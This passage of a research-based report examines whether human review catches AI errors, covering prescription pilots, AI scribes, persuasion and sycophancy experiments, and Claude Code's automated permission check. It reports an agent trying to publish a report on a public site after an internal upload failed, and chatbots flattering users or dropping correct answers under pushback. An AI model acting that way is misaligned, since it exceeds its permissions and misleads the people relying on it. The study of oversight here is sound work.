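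Without review, those 22 renewals would presumably have gone ahead, but the figures don't show whether any would have hurt a patient. Doctors who disagree with the AI may also be wrong. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the state's medical board, officials noted that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who could see the AI's work and may have been too ready to accept it. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

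The company also says it can make the system less cautious. That could help patients who need their medicine, but the first-phase results would then come from a different system than the one that later works without a doctor.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about the AI and its doctors together, but is little evidence about the AI alone. When the medical board called for the pilot's suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a doctor reviews every refill in the first phase. That will no longer be assured when the phase ends. In October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually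 operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### What older medical checks achieved

Hospitals made people check each other's work long before AI. In many children's hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before a child gets them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at one such hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and a second nurse checked more than 93% of those.

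Doses that got a full double-check had errors about as often as doses that required one but didn't get it (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). One likely reason is that only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the required number, were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result, such as the dose the first nurse had worked out. A second nurse who hears the answer before checking it may well repeat the first nurse's mistake.

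Where double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors than the others (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may know when a check is worthwhile, or more careful nurses may request checks more often. The study didn't assign checks at random, so its results fit either explanation.

The surgical safety checklist, which surgical teams use to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, has a similar history. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced it at eight hospitals that had agreed to take part. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Ontario later pushed its hospitals to adopt checklists and made them report publicly how often they used them. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical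 Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could be due to chance.

Surgeons and researchers have argued about this difference ever since. The hospitals in the first study had support and a reason to take the checklist seriously, whereas teams that use one because they have to report it may tick the boxes without doing the checks. But Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths and complications to prevent. The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have exaggerated the checklist's apparent effect. Ontario's figures are also compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death.

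In both the nurses' double-checks and the Michigan investigations, the second person mostly worked from the same answer or the same faulty rule as the first. Adding a person does little to reduce harm if that person has no new evidence. The problem in the Kenyan trial was different, as the check often produced good advice but the clinician didn't act on it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned some of an AI's decisions to human review, let the rest take effect, and measured who came to harm. The law often forbids such an experiment, as in Colorado. Researchers can estimate how the AI would have done alone, as *Triage Score* (2026) does with data from a second bail trial, in Utah. But these estimates depend on how people would have fared under decisions that nobody made.

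Serious harm is also rare, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose one unreviewed prescription renewal in 1,000 seriously hurts a patient, and review would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 renewals with review and 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Utah's pilot could come close to this experiment. The state plans to collect more data on health outcomes in the later phases. If the company chose at random which renewals a doctor must approve in advance, the state could compare the two groups' health outcomes. If doctors reviewed only 10% of renewals, the comparison would need about 190,000 renewals.

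## Why is persuasive AI advice hard to check?

Most of the wrong advice in the experiments above was short, such as a grade, a risk score or a figure in a table. LLMs also give reasons, answer follow-up questions and often agree with the person asking. This is useful when the advice is right, but it may make wrong advice harder to catch.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

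People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They solved 71% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 32% of those where it was set to be wrong, compared with 46% of puzzles for people without it. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

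Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer without thinking it through. But the 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people. If the people who asked it were otherwise as good at the puzzles as everyone else, about 27 of every 100 wrong answers they received replaced a right answer they would have reached alone. In most of the other cases where people followed the chatbot, they would have been wrong anyway.

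In a third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. A small bonus made no difference in Beck's experiment, which suggests that the feedback mattered more than the money, but Shaw and Nave didn't test the two separately.

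### Is it the confident tone?

Shaw and Nave think that people examine fluent, confident answers less because they treat them as authoritative. This is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm it, because the chatbot presented all its wrong answers confidently. A proper test would compare how people respond to the same wrong answers worded confidently and hesitantly.

Research on political persuasion suggests that the amount of information matters more than the tone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points and the AI by nearly 13.

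The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached on its methods. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12.

The number of claims predicted each group's persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Emphatic wording didn't explain the AI's advantage, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though it also used fewer hedges. An earlier study that Hackenburg and colleagues cite did link an LLM's persuasiveness to emphatic wording, so tone may still matter in some settings.

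Participants could barely tell when claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

A reviewer could look up the claims, but this takes longer when there are more of them. If each claim takes two minutes to check, 12 claims take 24 minutes and 37 take about an hour and a quarter, for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

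The AI in these conversations had instructions to persuade, which a diagnostic tool or legal assistant normally doesn't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from experiments with 76,977 people and 19 LLMs that such instructions can affect accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

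The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

### Starting from the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own view, and may then look mainly for evidence that fits the answer. People often test their own guesses this way. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them try other sets of three. People who guessed "increasing even numbers" tended to try sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit the guess, and rarely tried sets that could prove it wrong. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so their tests seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow.

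A doctor who starts from an AI's diagnosis could find several symptoms in the patient's record that fit it, without looking for the test result that rules it out. Some review systems therefore make people decide before showing them the AI's answer. However, seeing the answer early isn't always harmful. In Everett's trial, physicians who could use the AI from the start scored at least as well as those who answered first, probably because its advice was usually good.

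### When the AI agrees with its user

Disagreement gives people a reason to check. LLMs often remove that reason through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this effect by having 557 people play a version of Wason's game with GPT-5.1 in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence. The chatbot then gave them another example and they guessed again, for three rounds in total.

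| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Instructed to praise the user, with no rule for choosing examples | 11.8% |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions helped people no more than GPT-5.1 instructed to confirm their guesses, and both raised people's confidence by a similar amount.

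Batista and Griffiths show that this could mislead even a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. Let p(h) be the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis h. After they see an example d, Bayes' rule says that their new belief should be

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

In other words, a hypothesis gains support if it made the example likely. If the examples come from the real rule, the person gradually approaches the truth. But if the chatbot picks examples to fit the person's guess, that guess keeps predicting them well and the person becomes more and more sure of it. The average belief across many such people, whose guesses vary in proportion to p(h), doesn't change at all:

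E[p(h | d)] = p(h)

As a group they learn nothing, although each of them feels better informed.

The game took about five minutes, and players had no other way to test their guesses. A lawyer who suspects that a precedent applies can read the case instead of asking a chatbot for more examples. Objecting to the chatbot's answer doesn't replace reading the case. Batista and Griffiths cite tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases after the user disagreed. A reviewer who objects and gets an apology therefore learns little about who was right.

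Sycophancy also affects personal advice, where there is often no fact to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but on average 51% of the models' responses supported the poster.

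Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, those with the approving chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, though hearing it might have made the user reconsider. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval.

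### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation could show a reviewer where the AI went wrong, but the reviewer may just judge whether it sounds reasonable and never look at the evidence.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested AI explanations on 1,626 people, using an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with the AI's help saw its answer, and some saw how confident it was. Others also got an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer.

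Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes in the book reviews themselves and so learned to rely on it less.

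Vasconcelos (2022) is more optimistic, arguing in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. On this account, people weigh the effort of thinking about a task against what they expect to gain from it, so an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task itself won't change how much they rely on the AI.

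Both findings can hold because some explanations save the reviewer more work than others. Suppose an AI reports that a contract lets the customer cancel without a penalty. A reviewer given a paragraph of legal reasoning still has to read the contract to check it, while a reviewer told "see clause 14" can check that clause in a minute. The arguments in Bansal's law school questions were more like the legal reasoning, because people had to work through the logic problem to judge them. Only 2% of participants on that task reported using the explanations to validate the AI's answer.

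Easy checks have a weakness, because they lead the reviewer only to evidence the AI selected. Clause 14 may match the AI's claim exactly, while clause 30 makes an exception. Explanations that cite a reference help people catch commission errors but could make omission errors more likely, since a reviewer who has confirmed the reference may feel that the job is done. Berger's analysis suggested that explanations may also work better if people later learn whether the AI was right.

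A reassuring explanation may get less scrutiny than an alarming one. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this with LLMs as the reviewers. The models inspected code for security flaws using notes from another program, some of which were false. When a false note said that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a false note said that an existing check was missing, their accuracy never fell significantly, because they tended to look for the check and find it.

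The models could have checked either claim against the code they had. People may behave differently, but the British breast-screening readers also found fewer of the cancers that their AI had missed.

### When there is no reviewer

A professional reviewer usually has training, access to records and some responsibility for the result. Members of the public often have none of these when they ask a chatbot for advice. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite.

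People who try to check AI advice may do it badly. Batista and Griffiths describe research in which people searched the web with terms that matched what they already believed, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and didn't notice that their searches were biased. Someone who got a belief from a chatbot could easily search the same way, and would then seem to have independent support for it.

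Disclaimers are easy to add, but the evidence suggests they don't make AI advice much less persuasive. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read replies about a conflict. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but sycophantic replies swayed their judgement by about as much either way. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

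A notice such as "check important information" might work better than a label that only names the author, because it includes an instruction. But if the same notice appears under every answer, it doesn't help people decide which answers to check. The closest evidence is from Skitka's flight simulator study, where the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no detectable difference, but that is weak evidence of how a notice affects someone who uses a chatbot every day.

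A warning that appears only when the AI's confidence is low would be more informative. Bansal and colleagues tested something similar, a system that explained only its top answer when its confidence was high and its top two when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. One likely reason is that people who doubt an answer still have to find the right one.

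### Persuasive advice is often right

Advice that people find hard to resist can do a lot of good if it is usually correct. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the LLMs' claims as accurate, even though the models' task was to persuade people.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot raised average accuracy in the first experiment from 46% to about 51%, even though about half of its answers were wrong, because it helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. Given the size of those effects, it would have lowered overall accuracy only if it had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. An ordinary chatbot would be wrong far less often on such puzzles. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and they solved 33% when working alone. Those who used the chatbot regularly solved 71% of the puzzles where it was set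 to be right, but only 12% of those where it was set to be wrong.

Resisting good advice can also cause harm. The clinicians in Kenya often failed to act on sound alerts, and the radiologists in Rajpurkar's study gave too little weight to a more accurate AI. More persuasive advice might have helped patients in both cases.

An AI's persuasiveness is therefore most useful when right advice persuades people more than wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment the difference was small, as people followed 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. When people had money at stake and received feedback, they followed 92% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. A blander chatbot might have lowered the rates for both right and wrong answers.

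Persuasion also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their political experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring when people have months to reconsider, but a doctor may act on an AI's advice within minutes.

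## What becomes of review when AI is built into everyday tools?

In most of the experiments so far, people knew they were looking at advice and had little to do except judge it. At work, AI output often appears inside a program that people opened for another reason, such as a search engine, an inbox or a code editor. That changes review in four ways:

- The output arrives unasked. People who never decided to consult an AI have no obvious moment at which to decide how to check it.
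- It is already in the document. A chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until somebody uses it, but a mistake in a draft medical note stays in the patient's record unless somebody takes it out.
- Accepting takes one click, while checking takes minutes. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that comes to an hour and a half.
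- Requests come by the hundred. A programmer whose AI agent asks permission for each command may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, usually in the middle of other work.

### A precedent from a web search

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record of the decision cited a 2024 judgment called *R v J* three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. In October the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) sent the record to the boy's lawyers, who found that the judgment did not exist.

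The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome of the boy's challenge. The boy's lawyer accepted that several of the principles in the record were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the lawyer's criticisms of the others.

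The judges didn't explain where the citation came from. The Guardian understands that an internet search produced an AI summary containing the fictional case, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The CPS told the newspaper only that the error arose from online legal research.

The CPS already had a strict AI policy, which barred staff from using AI to make legal decisions and required human checks for accuracy. If the Guardian's account is right, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI, so she may not have realised that the policy applied. An instruction to check every citation in a legal database would have applied wherever the citation came from. The High Court had already said in 2025, in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, that lawyers have the same responsibility for AI research as for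 information from an internet search. After the error, the CPS reminded staff to cite case law from trusted legal sources.

### Notes that need only a signature

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the clinician to sign. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and the regulator's reasoning depends on that review.

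Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested how much clinicians would need to catch when reviewing scribes' notes. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. Some consultations were recordings of clinicians with actors, some were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rest.

An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). Two clinicians, one of them an author of the paper, rechecked 33 of the remaining findings and upheld 32.

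Some of the errors could have hurt a patient. One scribe recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

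The headline figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Under different standards, Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of a sample of the notes. They gave the scribes no patient records, and excluding the invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The study also had no human-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a company's evaluation of its own scribe that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits, which suggests that much of the problem predates AI. Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI but used none of them in the study.

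The census did not measure how many of these errors clinicians catch before they sign. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss fluent errors, because an invented calendar date looks like careful record-keeping, but they describe this as an inference. They cite another company's study that also suggests clinicians miss errors. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the flagged errors may not have been real, so the gap doesn't show how many the clinicians missed.

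Clinicians may do well at this task because their memory of the consultation gives them evidence that doesn't come from the AI. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, an LLM's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them, so they may be harder to spot than misheard words, which often look odd on the page. A clinician who signs the day's notes in one sitting may also remember the earlier patients poorly.

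Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because reviewers have to notice what isn't there. Software doesn't reliably catch them yet. In a companion study by the same team, AI models could usually tell notes with added or altered content from accurate ones, but were close to guessing when something was missing. The more sensitive of two specially designed methods caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of notes without one.

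Fox and colleagues therefore suggest where a clinician with little time should look:

- allergies, medicines and doses
- examinations that could not have taken place
- the patient's name and sex, if they don't come from an existing record
- the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, which one of the scribes often left out
- tests and prescriptions that the note records as done when the clinician only proposed them

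### Sending a draft to a patient

Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulated inbox and edited them as they saw fit. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

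At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

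All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. A doctor who hadn't kept up with vaccine guidance might have given the same outdated advice. It seems much less likely that most of them would have missed the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply from scratch.

In practice, clinicians often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in pilots, and reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use. Unused drafts can't mislead patients, which is somewhat reassuring, but these figures don't show how many errors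 remained in the replies that clinicians sent.

Ignoring drafts takes time too. The New York system generated a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which drafts often missed the clinical context and could give doctors more editing to do.

### Hundreds of permission requests

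Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. It can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, began replacing most of these requests with auto mode, an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the check blocked the attempt.

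Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

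The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They rejected only six, possibly because the 116 looked less dangerous.

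The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, although the low-prevalence effect could also contribute, since testers who had seen 50 harmless requests had good reason to expect another. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. At their early rate, the testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed the other 874.

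Programmers might do better on their own work than the testers did, because the testers weren't risking their own files, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption.

The experiment also doesn't show how often the testers or the automated check blocked a safe command. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified. A wrongful block usually does little harm, since the agent can try another way or ask the user. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

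### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's records of ordinary use fit the experiment. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. When the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Still, they show that users who approve almost every command will object to some requests, perhaps because plans come up less often and describe something users care about.

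Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or turned them off for a major class of commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed. Without an automated check, commands in these users' sessions would often run unchecked.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

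These figures are closer to evidence about real outcomes than the experiment is, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the 2.4% would be misleadingly low. Readers could compare the true rates of harm only if Anthropic reported the total number of sessions in each mode.

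The automated check makes mistakes too, missing 11% of the planted commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks built to find its weaknesses, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic continues to advise users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is easier if the automated check handles routine commands, because users then have fewer requests to read. The experiment didn't test whether users would read the remaining requests more carefully.

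### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

When agents run without interruption, more of the human review happens at the end, when somebody decides whether to accept the finished code. At Nuro, which runs agents overnight, engineers find completed changes waiting for review in the morning. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews. The teams that adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway, and the figure doesn't measure the changes' size or quality. But if reviewers have more changes to review and no extra time, they will spend less time on each one.

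A modest increase in volume can let many more errors through. Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes a week to review 100 changes, one in ten of which contains an error. Under the search curve in Lijo's model, with an average of five minutes to find an error, spending ten minutes on each change catches 86% of errors, and about 1.4 escape each week. If the number of changes rises by 25%, reviewers have eight minutes for each. The catch rate falls to 80%, and about 2.5 of the 12.5 errors escape. To keep escaped errors at the old level, the AI would have to cut the share of faulty changes from 10% to about 5.4%.

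An automated check like Anthropic's doesn't remove this work. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, which don't include saving a faulty tax calculation to the right folder. Reviewers of finished code can stop serious problems, as one did in the incident the UK AI Security Institute reported, but they need time to understand what the code does.

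An employer could require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Expertise improved the catch rate in most of the experiments on planted errors, so this might well help at first. But companies have fewer senior engineers than junior ones. If six colleagues each submit ten changes a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the senior engineer spends 20 hours a week on reviews. With 25% more changes, that becomes 25 hours. An engineer who has only ten hours for those 75 changes must either let some queue up or spend about eight minutes on each.

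## Which changes to the review process catch more errors?

Telling a senior engineer to be more careful doesn't help much if they have ten hours to review 75 code changes. A company could instead redesign the review, for example by changing when the reviewer sees the AI's answer or which outputs a person has to read. Researchers have tested several such designs, and many that lead people to reject more of the AI's wrong advice also lead them to reject more of its correct advice.

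### Making people think first

Some designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people before they can accept an AI's answer. This is meant to stop them from starting with the answer and looking only for evidence that supports it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

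| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion after a forced pause | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forced pause did much better than those who saw the suggestion immediately, but still much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the pause made people less accurate when the AI was right. Accuracy on those meals appears to have dropped from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, a forced pause would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is a rough estimate, since a drop that small could be due to chance.

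Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. On average, participants found the system more complex with a forced pause (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were about as willing to use it. More worryingly, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An employer that chooses software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with the version whose mistakes staff are least likely to catch.

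Later experiments are less encouraging. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In two experiments, people could choose when to see the AI's verdict or a similarity score, and this did not improve their overall accuracy. In a third, 86 people judged some pairs with the verdict on screen from the start. For other pairs they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The results work out as follows for every 1,000 pairs:

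| | AI errors that got through | Correct verdicts overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Verdict shown from the start | 21 | 56 | 77 |
| Decide first, see the verdict only on disagreement | 28 | 40 | 68 |

People who decided before seeing the AI's answer let more of its errors through. In 19 of those 28 cases, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement prompted a second look. They made up for this by wrongly overriding the AI less often, although the difference in total errors between the two designs could be due to chance.

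Everett and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to deciding first. Physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before using it. The physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI. Judging from the transcripts, this seems to have influenced the AI's opinion, which was meant to be independent. If so, the AI was a weaker check on their reasoning than it appeared.

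Requiring reviewers to answer questions is another way to make them pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a comparison group got no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference between it and the comparison group could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the comparison group.

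Deciding first may have other benefits. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed a judgement before looking at its output. Recording doctors' first answers would also let a hospital see how often the AI changed their minds for the better.

### Telling reviewers how reliable the AI is

In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers mostly stopped checking when they were given an error rate that was too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that accurate expectations of a system could reduce automation bias in people.

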